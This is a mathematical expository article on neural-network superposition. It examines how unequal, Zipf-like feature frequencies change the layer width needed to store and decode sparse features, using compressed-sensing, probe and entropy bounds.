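# How many features fit a given width when feature frequencies are unequal

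## Features, width and the assumption of equal frequency

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its activations. The length of that list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned usually describe the activations in terms of features, which are properties that some inputs have and others don't, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Language models appear to represent many more features than their layers have dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that even if only the tokens of the vocabulary (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) counted as features, more than fifty thousand features would have to share at most a few thousand dimensions.

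Several groups have calculated how many features a given width can hold, and most of their calculations assume that every feature is active equally often. A few words appear in almost every sentence, but most hardly ever appear. If feature frequencies are similarly unequal, the calculations need redoing, and it is not obvious whether the required width would go up or down.

### Directions, superposition and interference

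*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the picture that these calculations share. Each feature has a direction in activation space. The activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read a feature back, one takes the inner product of the activation vector with a vector chosen for that feature.

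A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions have to overlap, so a readout for one feature also picks up a little of the others that are active. This is called interference. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions, while keeping the features recoverable. Without the requirement that they be recoverable, any number of features would fit, since even a plane contains infinitely many directions.

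*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. The first feature adds +1 to the single activation and the second adds −1, so the activation is 0 when neither is active. A decoder that detects the first feature when the activation is above +1/2 and the second when it is below −1/2 is correct whenever at most one feature is active. When both are active, their contributions cancel and the activation is again 0, so the decoder detects neither.

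Suppose two features share an axis and each is active on one input in 100,000, independently of the other. Both are then active on one input in ten billion, and each such input produces two errors. Keeping one feature and always guessing that the other is absent would produce one error per 100,000 inputs, which is 50,000 times the error rate of sharing the axis.

The same comparison works in larger spaces. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) starts from a layer in which each of the d dimensions represents one feature, then places one extra feature opposite an existing one. The gain is proportional to the frequency p and the added error to p², so for rare, independent features, a layout without overlap is never the best one.

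Unequal frequencies complicate even the one-dimensional example. If a feature active on 70% of inputs is placed opposite one active on one input in a million, the two collide on only seven inputs in ten million, so the total number of errors is tiny. But the rare feature is lost on 70% of the inputs where it is active, while the common one is almost never lost. The choice of which features share an axis therefore determines whether the rare feature is readable at all, whereas it makes no difference when frequencies are equal.

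### The sparse Boolean model

The calculations that follow use a simplified version of this picture. There are m candidate features. Feature i has the value x_i = 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not, and it is active with probability p_i, independently of all the others. The layer has width d and stores the sum of the active features' directions:

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_m w_m,

where w_i is the direction of feature i. The set of features active on one input is the support, and the expected size of the support is K = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m. The model is sparse when K is much smaller than m.

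If the directions have length one, reading feature i along its own direction gives

⟨w_i, h⟩ = x_i + (the sum of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ over the other active features j).

The first term is the signal and the second is the interference. For random directions, *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives interference on the order of √(k/d), where k is the number of active features and d is the width. With ten active features and a width of 1,000, the interference is typically about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. Interference can have either sign, so it can make an absent feature look present or hide one that is there.

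The model treats features as Boolean and independent, and both are simplifications. In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, an active feature also has a strength, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which the network has to reproduce. Boolean features are easier to analyse because they only have to be told apart from their absence. Independence is a cruder simplification, since real properties of text go together. For example, a passage that mentions a dog is more likely than most to mention a leash. The model also covers only storage. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing new features from stored ones takes far more neurons than storing them.

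### Recovering many unknowns from few measurements

The activations give the decoder d linear equations in m unknowns. When m exceeds d, such a system has either no solution or infinitely many, so the equations alone cannot determine the unknowns. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies the case where most of the unknowns are zero. Its central finding is that such a sparse vector can sometimes be recovered from far fewer measurements than it has entries.

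*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with colours. In its example, red, green and blue are represented by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal amounts of all three colours cancel. Nobody can tell from the point alone which colour produced it. But if every colour may use at most two of the three primaries, and no negative amounts, only the dark red could have produced it.

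Suppose two different vectors with at most k nonzero entries each produced the same activations. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would produce zero. That cannot happen if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, which holds for random directions when d is at least 2k. So the sparse solution is unique. It can still be hard to find, because with a million features and ten active, there are roughly 3 × 10^53 supports to try.

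ℓ1 minimization avoids the search. Among all the vectors that would produce the observed activations, it picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. In the colour example the candidates are (1/3 + t, t, t) for every number t. The sum is smallest at t = 0, where it is 1/3, against 7/3 for the salmon, so the method returns the dark red. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, restate the classical theorem for superposition: with suitable directions, ℓ1 minimization recovers every vector with at most k nonzero entries exactly, at a width of order k log(m/k).

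The choice of decoder deserves care because a network has no obvious way to solve an optimization problem between one layer and the next. The simplest decoder in the literature is a linear probe with a threshold, which computes one inner product per feature and counts the feature as active if the result exceeds a fixed value. The next layer can do this in a single step. ℓ1 minimization does require solving an optimization problem, but it is more powerful because it considers all the features together. An unrestricted decoder can be any function from activations to supports, and it is useful for proving limits that apply to every decoder.

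Such proofs must assume limited numerical precision, because with exact real numbers a layer of width one could store each feature i as 2^i, and the sum would show which features are active.

### How equal frequency enters the theory

One way to assume equal frequency is to give every feature the same probability p of being active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues do this in their random-support model, where each entry of x is 1 with probability p. Elhage and colleagues define a separate sparsity for each feature but "in practice" use a single value for all of them. They do vary the features' importance, which is the weight of each feature's error in the training loss, but important features are no more common than unimportant ones. Guo and colleagues also begin with a common value, p = K/m, before they turn to unequal frequencies.

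Li and colleagues instead fix the number of active features at k and draw the active set uniformly from all sets of k features, so each feature has frequency k/m. This is nearly the same as the common-p model, in which all sets of k features are equally likely among inputs with exactly k active features. The difference is that the number of active features varies in the common-p model. For a million features with p = 0.00001, its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is a little over 3.

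Some results are stated without feature frequencies. Garg and colleagues require accurate readout on every input with at most k active features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, also fix a limit on the number of active features and require a small error on every input within it. Such a guarantee covers unlikely combinations of active features as fully as likely ones, which takes more width than covering only the likely ones.

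Equal frequency is useful because it makes the features symmetric. Li and colleagues can analyse only the case where the first k features are active, since any other set of k features would give the same answer. Guo and colleagues can assign all represented features the same length and the same bias. The statistics of the input reduce to two numbers, m and k (or K). When the frequencies differ, supports of the same size no longer have the same probability. Among inputs with exactly k active features, the probability of a given support is proportional to the product of the odds p_i/(1 − p_i) of its members. Errors on common and rare features are also no longer interchangeable.

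### Frequencies like those of words

Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is about half as frequent as the first, the third about a third as frequent, and so on. Liu and colleagues cite the law in support of power-law feature frequencies, and they find that token frequencies nearly follow it. Tokens are not the same as features, so this does not establish how feature frequencies are distributed, but it does make equal frequency a strange default. A property such as "is written in English" is almost certainly active more often than "mentions this particular minor politician".

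A power law describes the fall-off with a single number. Rank the features from most to least frequent and let

p_i = K · i^(−α) / (1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + … + m^(−α)).

The frequency exponent α sets how steeply frequency drops with rank, and the denominator makes the frequencies add up to K. All features are equally frequent at α = 0 and follow Zipf's law at α = 1.

The formula does not work for every K, because no probability can exceed one. Liu and colleagues note that this caps the expected number of active features. For a million features and α = 1, the cap is about 14.4.

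All the later calculations use one example with m = 1,000,000 features and three values of α. On average, K = 10 features are active per input. The figures in the table are calculated directly from the formula.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of feature 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0050 | 0.695 |
| Frequency of feature 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00016 | 0.00069 |
| Frequency of feature 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0000050 | 0.00000069 |
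| Top-ranked features that supply half of all activity | 500,000 | about 250,000 | about 750 |
| Expected number active among the rarest 900,000 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 1.6 |

At α = 1 the frequencies are p_i ≈ 0.695/i, so the most common feature is active on about 70% of inputs and the rarest on one input in 1.4 million. The ten most common features are more than 10^54 times as likely to form the support as the ten rarest, whereas at α = 0 the two sets are equally likely. The inequality is milder at α = 0.5. Feature 1 is 500 times as frequent as under equal frequency, but it is active on only one input in 200, and the most common quarter of the features supplies half of the activity.

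Even at α = 1, an average input contains 1.6 active features from the rarest 900,000, and about four inputs in five contain at least one. A layer that ignored these features would therefore make errors on most inputs.

Whether that counts as failure depends on the success criterion, meaning which errors are allowed and on which inputs. A layer of width 750 without superposition could give each of the 750 most common features its own dimension and drop the rest. At α = 1, this layer captures half of all activity while storing fewer than one feature in a thousand, but it gets the complete support right on fewer than one input in a hundred. That might be tolerable if the criterion is average error, but not if every feature must be right on every input. At α = 0, the same layer captures only 0.075% of the activity, which is too little under either criterion.

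The answer also depends on the decoder. In the one-dimensional example, a threshold was enough to read both features almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout of the same activation, with no threshold, explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the two features are. A decoder can also use the feature frequencies when they are unequal. Supports of the same size are equally probable under equal frequency, but with unequal frequencies one may be more probable, and it is the sensible guess when both explain the activations about equally well.

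## Which equal-frequency bounds still hold when frequencies differ

A bound on width holds whatever the feature frequencies are if its success criterion covers every possible set of active features. If the criterion instead averages over inputs, the frequencies can change the width a layer needs.

### Five success criteria

Let X be the number of features that a decoder gets wrong on a random input, counting both missed features and false alarms. Five criteria are worth distinguishing:

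- Correct on every support of size k. The decoder makes no errors on any input with at most k active features.
- All features correct on a typical input. The probability that X is 1 or more is below some small number, such as 1%.
- Few expected errors per input. The mean of X is far below one.
- A stated precision and recall for each feature. Recall is the share of a feature's occurrences that the decoder detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Both have to exceed a fixed level for every feature separately.
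- Low frequency-weighted loss. The average error, summed over features, is small compared with the total activity K. A feature that the decoder never detects adds its own frequency to the loss, so common features count for more.

If the decoder outputs only zeros and ones, and all features are equally important, the squared-error loss equals the mean of X, but how large a value is acceptable depends on the criterion. In the running example with K = 10, a decoder that outputs zero for every feature has a loss of 10. Reducing this to 1 would count as good progress in training, but it would still leave an average of one error per input.

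If the expected number of errors is small, all features are usually correct, because the probability of at least one error can't exceed the expected number of errors. The converse can fail when a few draws produce a huge number of errors. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, give an extreme example for a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features. If one active feature has an unusually large readout, many of its pairs with inactive features cross the threshold together. They simulated 1,024 active features out of 1,024^64, which is far more than any network could have. At one width, all 4,096 simulated draws were fully correct, yet the expected number of errors was about 3 × 10^19. For reading features back rather than computing with them, they find that the two criteria need the same width to first order.

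### One rare feature

In the running example at α = 1, the rarest feature is active on one input in 1.4 million. A layer that reads every other feature perfectly but never detects this one would still get all features right on 99.99993% of inputs. Its expected number of errors would be 0.0000007 per input, and its loss would be negligible. But it would fail on every support that contains the feature, and the feature's recall would be zero.

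Suppose the layer always detects the feature when it is active, but also reports it wrongly on one input in 10,000. Recall is perfect and the expected number of errors is still only 0.0001 per input, but precision is about 0.7%, because there are 144 false alarms for every correct detection. At the same false-alarm rate, the most common feature would have a precision above 99.98%, and under equal frequencies every feature would have a precision of 9%. To reach a precision of 50%, a feature's false-alarm rate can't be higher than its own frequency, so rare features need a much stricter readout than common ones.

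The criteria also differ in how many rare features a layer can drop. The table shows roughly how many it can drop, starting with the rarest, if it reads the rest perfectly. These figures come directly from the power-law formula.

| Criterion | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on every support, or some recall for every feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All features correct on 99% of inputs | 1,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
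| At most 10% of activity missed | 100,000 | 190,000 | 760,000 |

Unequal frequencies make no difference in the first row and help a little in the second, where the layer has to store more than 98% of the features even at α = 1. Only the loss criterion allows it to drop most of them. Dropping them saves less width than the reduction in feature count suggests, because the bounds below depend on the number of features only through its logarithm. Going from 1,000,000 features to 240,000 reduces the natural logarithm from 13.8 to 12.4.

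### Bounds that cover every support

The bound for ℓ1 minimization, d = O(k log(m/k)), covers every support of size k. Shi and colleagues give the usual condition on the directions, restricted isometry, which means that small groups of directions are nearly perpendicular, so the length of a sparse vector barely changes when the layer encodes it. Random directions have this property with high probability. The logarithm comes from the number of groups for which the property must hold. There are roughly (m/k)^k supports of size k, ignoring a less important factor, and the logarithm of that number is k log(m/k).

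Linear probes need more width. Garg and colleagues consider features with values between −1 and 1, and require each probe to return its feature's value to within a fixed error ε on every input with at most k active features. They prove that

d = O(k² log m) is sufficient, and d = Ω((k²/log k) · log(m/k)) is necessary,

where Ω marks a lower bound up to a constant factor. The constants depend on ε. The two expressions differ only by logarithmic factors, so the required width grows almost with the square of k.

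The upper bound follows from giving each feature a direction whose coordinates are +1/√d or −1/√d at random. The inner product of two such directions is a sum of d random signs divided by d, and the probability that its size exceeds μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs of features. Once d exceeds (4 log m)/μ², the probabilities for all the pairs add up to less than one, so some choice of directions keeps the size of every inner product at most μ. Such directions are called incoherent. If k features are active, the interference on any probe is then at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k makes this bound ε and gives a width of (4k² log m)/ε².

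This argument uses only the largest overlap between two directions. When m is much larger than d, some pair must overlap by at least about 1/√d, so no argument of this kind can cover more than about √d active features. For linear probes, the lower bound shows that no proof can improve on this limit by more than logarithmic factors.

The lower bound has to rule out every choice of feature directions and probes. Showing that some feature directions must overlap isn't enough, because the probe for a feature need not point along the feature's own direction. Garg and colleagues even construct layers in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and linear probes can still read every feature. Their proof therefore uses the m × m matrix of inner products between probes and feature directions. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, since each probe has to respond to its own feature, and its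 rank is at most d, since all the vectors lie in d dimensions.

By a 2003 theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with n rows, ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than η has rank at least of order (log n)/(η² log(1/η)). If a layer is too narrow to meet this bound with η = ε/k, at least one probe must respond to some other feature by more than ε/k.

One such pair does little damage, but the theorem applies to any group of m/(4k + 1) features, so every group of that size contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of edges in a graph where every group of points of a given size contains an edge. With features as points and interfering pairs as edges, this gives a minimum number of interfering pairs. That minimum is high enough that some probe must respond to at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of those responses have the same sign. When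 only k features with same-sign responses are active, the responses add up to more than ε and the probe fails.

The lower bound requires ε to exceed √5 · k^(3/2)/√m. Shi and colleagues state it more narrowly, for ε below 1/2, k at most of order log m, and m sufficiently large. Garg and colleagues also prove a version for Boolean features, where the probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. This version requires k to be below √m and still holds if the probe has a bias and an increasing activation function.

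These bounds depend on k but not on the frequencies p_i, so the sufficient widths hold for any frequencies, as long as inputs with more than k active features are rare enough to ignore. For example, if 99.9% of inputs have at most k active features, a layer that handles every support up to size k gets all its features right on at least 99.9% of inputs.

The necessary width also holds for any frequencies, but only when the guarantee must cover every support. The input used at the end of the proof to make the probe fail may practically never occur. If it consists of 21 features from the rarest 900,000 at α = 1, those features are all active together on fewer than one input in 10^108. A criterion that averages over inputs can give such rare inputs negligible weight. For a given k, unequal frequencies can reduce the required width only under this kind of criterion.

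### How many features are active at once

The frequencies still affect k itself. If the features are independent, the number of active features has mean K and variance

p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2) + … + p_m(1 − p_m) = K − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_m²).

For a fixed K, the sum of the squared frequencies is smallest when all the frequencies are equal. Unequal frequencies therefore make the number of active features less variable, because a feature that is active on nearly every input adds to the mean but little to the variance.

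Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, calls this well known and proves stronger results in the same direction. One is that, for any k of at least K, the probability that more than k features are active is never higher than it would be under equal frequencies. A value of k that is large enough for equal frequencies is therefore large enough for any independent features with the same K.

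In the running example, the variance is almost exactly 10 at α = 0 and α = 0.5, and about 9.2 at α = 1. The ten most common features account for 94% of the reduction, because p_i² is tiny for all the others. The next table gives the smallest k that covers a given share of inputs. The values come from the exact distribution at α = 1 and from a very close Poisson approximation at α = 0 and α = 0.5.

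| Share of inputs with at most k active features | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 99.9% | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 99.99% | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| 99.9999% | 28 | 28 | 27 |

So even Zipf's law changes k by at most one in this table. With K = 10, the most likely number of active features also stays between 9 and 11, whatever the individual frequencies. This follows from Darroch's theorem that the most likely value is within one of the mean, which is cited in *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019), a review of sums of this kind.

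A large reduction in k would need features that are active almost all the time. In the most extreme case, ten features are active on every input and the others never are, so k = 10 covers all inputs. Compared with k = 21, this would reduce k log(m/k) from about 226 to 115 (using natural logarithms and leaving out the constant factor) and k² log m by a factor of 4.4. But a feature that never changes gives the next layer no information, so this hardly counts as storing more features.

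With k = 21, the lower bound for probes applies to errors ε between about 0.22 and 1/2. Without their constants, the expressions for the sufficient and necessary probe widths are about 6,100 and 1,600. With its constant included, the upper-bound proof gives 16k² log m, or about 97,000 dimensions, for Boolean features and a threshold of 1/2. That is still superposition, with ten features per dimension, but it is much wider than the few thousand dimensions of a typical language-model layer.

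All these values of k rely on features occurring independently. When features tend to occur together, the number active at once can vary much more, so k has to be larger.

### Supports chosen against the directions

The probe bounds grow with k² because they must hold even for supports that an adversary picks after seeing the directions. If the support is independent of the directions, the k inner products that make up the interference mostly cancel. The interference is then of order √(k/d), and a width d of order k log m makes it small enough for all m features at once.

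An adversary can instead search m features for the k whose directions line up best with one probe. Their inner products with the probe are unusually large and all have the same sign, so they add up without canceling. The total is of order k√(log(m/k)/d), and keeping it below a fixed threshold takes a width d of order k² log m when k is small compared with m. With a million features in 5,000 dimensions, 21 features picked at random typically produce interference of about 0.065, while the 21 that line up best with the probe produce about 1.3, which is more than the signal.

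Proposition 8.1 of Li and colleagues bounds the width d needed to compute ANDs of pairs of features in the worst case. The directions are random Gaussian vectors, and the probe for a pair adds the readouts of its two features and compares the sum with 3/2. For some constants c < C, the layer is almost certainly correct on every support of size up to k if d is at least C · k² log m, and almost certainly wrong on some support of size k if d is at most c · k² log m. On random supports, a width of order k log m is enough.

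The proof that the narrower layer fails uses an input with k active features. One belongs to a chosen pair whose other feature is inactive, and the remaining k − 1 are the features that align best with the probe. Without interference the sum would be about 1, but interference pushes it above 3/2, so the layer's output wrongly indicates that both features in the pair are active. The proposition assumes that log k is small compared with log m, and it applies to this kind of probe, not to decoders in general.

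Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for reading features back. When the set of active features is random, their result allows an expected number of active features just below order d/log m. For Gaussian directions, their guarantee for every set of active features covers only sets of size up to order √(d/log m), and they prove that no more than order √d is possible.

They also give an exact test of whether a layer works on every support of size k, when each probe points along its feature's own direction and has its own threshold. The test uses each feature's inner products with all the other directions. For every feature, the sum of the k largest positive inner products, plus the sizes of the k − 1 most negative ones, must be smaller than the squared length of the feature's own direction. The positive terms give the worst possible false alarm and the negative terms give the worst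 possible loss of signal, so the threshold has to fit between that false alarm and the signal that remains after the loss.

To apply the test to the running example, suppose that the million features have random directions of length one in 5,000 dimensions, so that their inner products are approximately Gaussian. For an average feature, the total is about 0.96 at k = 8 and 1.09 at k = 9. The layer can therefore guarantee correct readout on every support for at most eight active features, while the average input has ten. But if the inputs are random and every threshold is 1/2, the same layer misreads one or more of the million features on fewer than one input in a hundred million.

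The gap is specific to simple decoders such as probes. With ℓ1 minimization, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover every support. Li and colleagues cite a result that typical sparse vectors need a width of the same order, with a constant of about 2.

"Random supports" in these papers means that all features are equally frequent. For random directions, a width of order k log m is sufficient even without this assumption. This follows from symmetry rather than from a published theorem about unequal frequencies. If the directions are independent draws from the same distribution and every probe uses the same rule, then all supports of size k have the same probability of causing an error over the choice of directions, so the average doesn't depend on how often each support occurs. A width that is sufficient for uniformly random supports is therefore also sufficient, on average over the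 directions, when feature frequencies follow a power law. This holds for both the probability that all features are correct and the expected number of errors. It also holds for correlated features, as long as the number active rarely exceeds k.

Precision is an exception. The symmetry gives every feature the same false-alarm rate on supports that don't contain it, and a rate that barely lowers precision for a common feature can produce more false alarms than true detections for a rare one.

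The symmetry argument also doesn't establish whether this much width is necessary. It assumes a layer that doesn't use the frequencies when assigning directions or reading them. A layer that gives common features more separation, or a decoder that treats rare features as less likely to be present, might need less width.

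## Counting effective features with entropy

A decoder can identify the support from the activations only if the activations carry enough information to specify it. The feature frequencies determine how much information is needed. This requirement limits the width for every choice of directions and every decoder, including decoders that use the frequencies.

### The entropy of the support

Learning that an event of probability p has happened provides log(1/p) of information. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A feature of frequency p therefore provides, on average,

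h(p) = p log(1/p) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − p)).

This is the binary entropy function. For independent features the entropies add, so the support has entropy h(p_1) + … + h(p_m), or Σ h(p_i) for short. A decoder that is always right needs activations that carry at least this much information. Allowing occasional errors lowers the limit slightly, by less than 3 nats for a 1% error rate in the running example.

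For small p, the second term of h(p) is approximately p, which gives h(p) ≈ p log(e/p). Let q_i = p_i/K be feature i's share of all activity, so that the shares add up to one. Then

Σ h(p_i) ≈ K log(e/K) + K · Σ q_i log(1/q_i) = K log(e·M/K),

where M is the exponential of Σ q_i log(1/q_i), the Shannon entropy of the shares. When all m features are equally frequent, M = m. The formula for unequal frequencies is therefore the equal-frequency formula with M in place of m, which is why M can be called the effective number of features. If someone picks an activation at random and asks which feature it belongs to, the answer is as uncertain as a choice among M equally likely features.

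The approximation is slightly too high when some features are very common. In the running example at α = 1, it gives 79.9 nats, while the exact sum is 79.4.

### How M grows with the number of features

Suppose that K stays fixed while m grows. For α below 1, M tends to a constant fraction of m:

M/m → e^(−α/(1−α)) / (1 − α).

The fraction is about 0.74 at α = 0.5 and 0.09 at α = 0.8. Even a fraction of 0.09 lowers the entropy by only 2.4 nats per active feature, because the entropy depends on the logarithm of M. The convergence is slow when α is close to 1, so the formula is inaccurate there even with a million features.

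At α = 1, M is about 0.75 · √m · log m. The square root appears because, under Zipf's law, each tenfold range of ranks supplies about the same share of activity, so ranks 10 to 100 supply about as much as ranks 100,000 to 1,000,000. The logarithm of a random activation's rank is therefore spread almost evenly between 0 and log m, and its average is about half of log m. For very large m, the entropy limit is about half its value under equal frequency.

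When α is above 1, the total entropy stays bounded however many features are added. The power-law formula then needs a cap, since it would give the most common features frequencies above 1. With K = 10 and α = 1.5, three features are active on every input, and the others follow the power law, scaled so that their frequencies sum to 7. The total entropy is about 26.7 nats for a million features and stays below 27 for any larger number, because the added features almost never occur.

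The next table gives M, the entropy, and two other counts of effective features for the running example, all calculated from the power-law formula.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of features, M | 1,000,000 | 739,000 | 10,900 |
| Entropy of the support, in nats | 125 | 122 | 79 |
| Inverse of Σ q_i² | 1,000,000 | 278,000 | 126 |
| Top-ranked features that supply 90% of activity | 900,000 | 810,000 | 237,000 |

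Zipf's law reduces the effective number of features by almost 99% but the entropy by only a little over a third. Additional features also add less entropy under Zipf's law. Doubling m to two million adds 6.9 nats at α = 0 and 3.9 nats at α = 1.

### Why M is not a cut-off

The three counts in the table agree or nearly agree when frequencies are equal, but at α = 1 they differ by factors of 20 to nearly 2,000. The sum Σ q_i² is the probability that two activations picked at random belong to the same feature. At α = 1, the sum comes almost entirely from the ten most common features, so its inverse carries very little information about the tail. The inverse is the right count for studying collisions or how much the number of active features varies. Using it in place of M in the entropy formula would give 35 nats, less than half the true value. Using the number of features that cover 90% of activity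 would give 111 nats, which is too high.

M is not the number of features worth storing. At α = 1, a layer that stored only the 10,900 most common features would get the complete support right on about 4% of inputs.

The features ranked below 10,900 supply 31% of the activity but 51% of the entropy, because a rare feature provides more information when it is active. The rarest feature provides 14.2 nats when it occurs, compared with 0.36 nats for the most common one. M is small because the common features are predictable, so the layer can use little information to represent them, but it still needs a great deal for whichever rare features occur.

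Dropping features barely lowers the entropy if the support has to be right on most inputs. At α = 1, a 1% error allowance permits dropping about 14,000 features, which lowers the entropy by only 0.15 nats.

### Crowded inputs

The entropy is an average over inputs, but a layer's width is fixed, so the layer must also have room for inputs with far more active features than average. One way to count the room needed is to suppose that the activations can take only a finite number of distinguishable values. To identify the support correctly on 99% of inputs, the layer needs a different value for each support in a collection that covers 99% of inputs. The smallest such collection consists of the most probable supports.

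At α = 0, the collection contains every support of up to 17 features and about 60% of those with 18, so the logarithm of its size is about 212 nats. At α = 1, a normal approximation with a correction for skewness gives roughly 140 nats. Both figures are well above the corresponding entropies, although the ratio between them is similar to the ratio between the entropies. The entropy alone is therefore a generous limit for a single layer. A layer could approach this limit only if it could encode many inputs together and give those with many active features the space that the others don't need, as data compression does.

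### From nats to dimensions

To convert an amount of information into a width, we need to know how much information each dimension can carry. With exact real numbers and Boolean features, there is no upper limit, as storing feature i as 2^i showed. *"Compressed" Compressed Sensing* (Reeves and Gastpar, 2010) shows that random real weights also work, with probability one, whenever the features take finitely many values. No physical system could read such a sum, because neighbouring values would be far too close together.

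Limiting the precision is a simple way to exclude this. A dimension that holds one of 256 values carries at most 8 bits, or 5.5 nats. Dividing the entropy limit in nats by 5.5 gives a lower limit on the width.

Another way is to add Gaussian noise to each dimension. The most information that a dimension can then carry is its channel capacity,

½ log(1 + SNR) nats,

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. Wu and Verdú (2011), in *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, use the same conversion. They divide the information that a reconstruction requires by the capacity of one measurement. In general, only nonlinear encodings can reach the resulting limit, and only when they encode long sequences together. A layer that adds up directions may need more width.

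The SNR usually isn't independent of the width. If every feature direction has length one, a wider layer spreads the same signal over more dimensions, while each new dimension brings its own noise. With noise of standard deviation σ in each dimension, the activations can carry at most

(d/2) · log(1 + V/(dσ²)) nats,

where V = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance of the number of active features. The table shows the lower limits on width under each assumption.

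| What limits each dimension | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits of precision | 23 | 23 | 15 |
| SNR of 1 in every dimension | 362 | 353 | 230 |
| Directions of length one, σ = 0.1 | 108 | 103 | 56 |

In the last row, the information cannot exceed V/(2σ²) nats at any width, so no layer is wide enough if the noise is too strong. In the running example, where each active feature has a signal of 1, σ must be below about 0.20 at α = 0 and 0.24 at α = 1. Unequal frequencies therefore allow slightly more noise as well as a narrower layer.

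*Information theoretic bounds for Compressed Sensing* (Aeron, Saligrama and Zhao, 2008) proves a similar result for the criterion that covers every support of size k. It also uses directions of length one, and it defines the SNR as 1/σ². Identifying the support requires an SNR of order log m, regardless of the number of measurements. At that SNR, on the order of k log(m/k) measurements are necessary and sufficient.

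The widths in the table depend heavily on the noise model, and it is hard to say which model describes a trained network. The comparison between columns is more stable, since in all three rows Zipf's law lowers the limit by a third to a half and α = 0.5 barely changes it. The widths are also far smaller than the thousands of dimensions that linear probes need in the same example. Fitting a million features into 23 dimensions of 8 bits each would put more than 43,000 features in each dimension, and a decoder would probably have to search an enormous number of possible sets of active features to read them.

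### Features with real-valued strengths

The calculation changes if an active feature also has a strength that can be any real number in some range and the decoder has to recover it exactly. One noiseless measurement no longer suffices if the decoder has to be reasonably stable, because the strengths themselves contain unlimited information. Wu and Verdú measure how fast this information grows with precision, using a quantity that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1959, the information dimension. For a random number X, it is

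the limit, as r grows, of H(⌊rX⌋)/log r,

where ⌊rX⌋ is X rounded down to a grid of spacing 1/r, and H is the entropy of the rounded value.

A feature with frequency p, whose strength when active is uniform between 0 and 1, has an entropy of about h(p) + p log r when its strength is rounded to r levels. The first term is the entropy of whether the feature is active, and the second comes from its strength. As r grows, the entropy divided by log r approaches p, so the feature's information dimension equals its frequency.

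Wu and Verdú prove that, for independent and identically distributed features, the smallest possible number of measurements per feature approaches the information dimension as the number of features grows. For m features of frequency p, the limit is mp = K dimensions, which no longer includes the logarithm of m. A width slightly above K is enough, and a linear encoder with random Gaussian directions does as well as the best nonlinear one.

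If the frequencies differ but the features are still independent, the entropies of the rounded values still add. The information dimension of the whole input is therefore p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m = K, however the frequencies are spread. This suggests that the noiseless limit depends only on K. The theorem about identical features doesn't prove this, but two of Wu and Verdú's other results apply to unequal frequencies because they hold for any random vector.

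These results use the Minkowski dimension, which measures how many small balls it takes to cover a set. For an error probability ε, the relevant dimension is the lowest of any set that contains the input with probability at least 1 − ε. A decoder whose output changes at most in proportion to changes in its input needs at least that many measurements. Any larger number is enough for almost every choice of directions, although the decoder may then satisfy only a weaker form of continuity.

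With sparse features, the inputs with k active features fill k-dimensional pieces of space. The relevant dimension is the smallest k such that at most k features are active on a share 1 − ε of inputs. The previous section calculated that this is 18 for 99% of inputs at all three values of α. So 18 dimensions are necessary for the first kind of decoder, and 19 are sufficient for the second, whether the frequencies are equal or follow Zipf's law. The value of 18 exceeds K = 10 because K is small enough for random variation in the number of active features to matter.

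Wu and Verdú also give a simpler lower bound for arbitrary vectors, the information dimension minus εm. It is useless here because it is negative: with a million features and ε = 1%, it equals 10 − 10,000. Requiring zero error would not help either. *Lossless Linear Analog Compression* (Alberti, Bölcskei and colleagues, 2016) proves that more than s measurements suffice to recover random s-sparse vectors with zero error probability. But if features are independent, all million have a tiny probability of being active together, so s is a million unless something caps the number active. The paper also gives special distributions for which fewer than s measurements suffice, so the matching lower bound needs an extra condition.

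*Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing* (2011) proves that, for specially constructed directions, a fast iterative decoder can reach this limit without searching through supports. The result is asymptotic, with the ratio of measurements to features held fixed, so it doesn't guarantee much about 19 dimensions and a million features.

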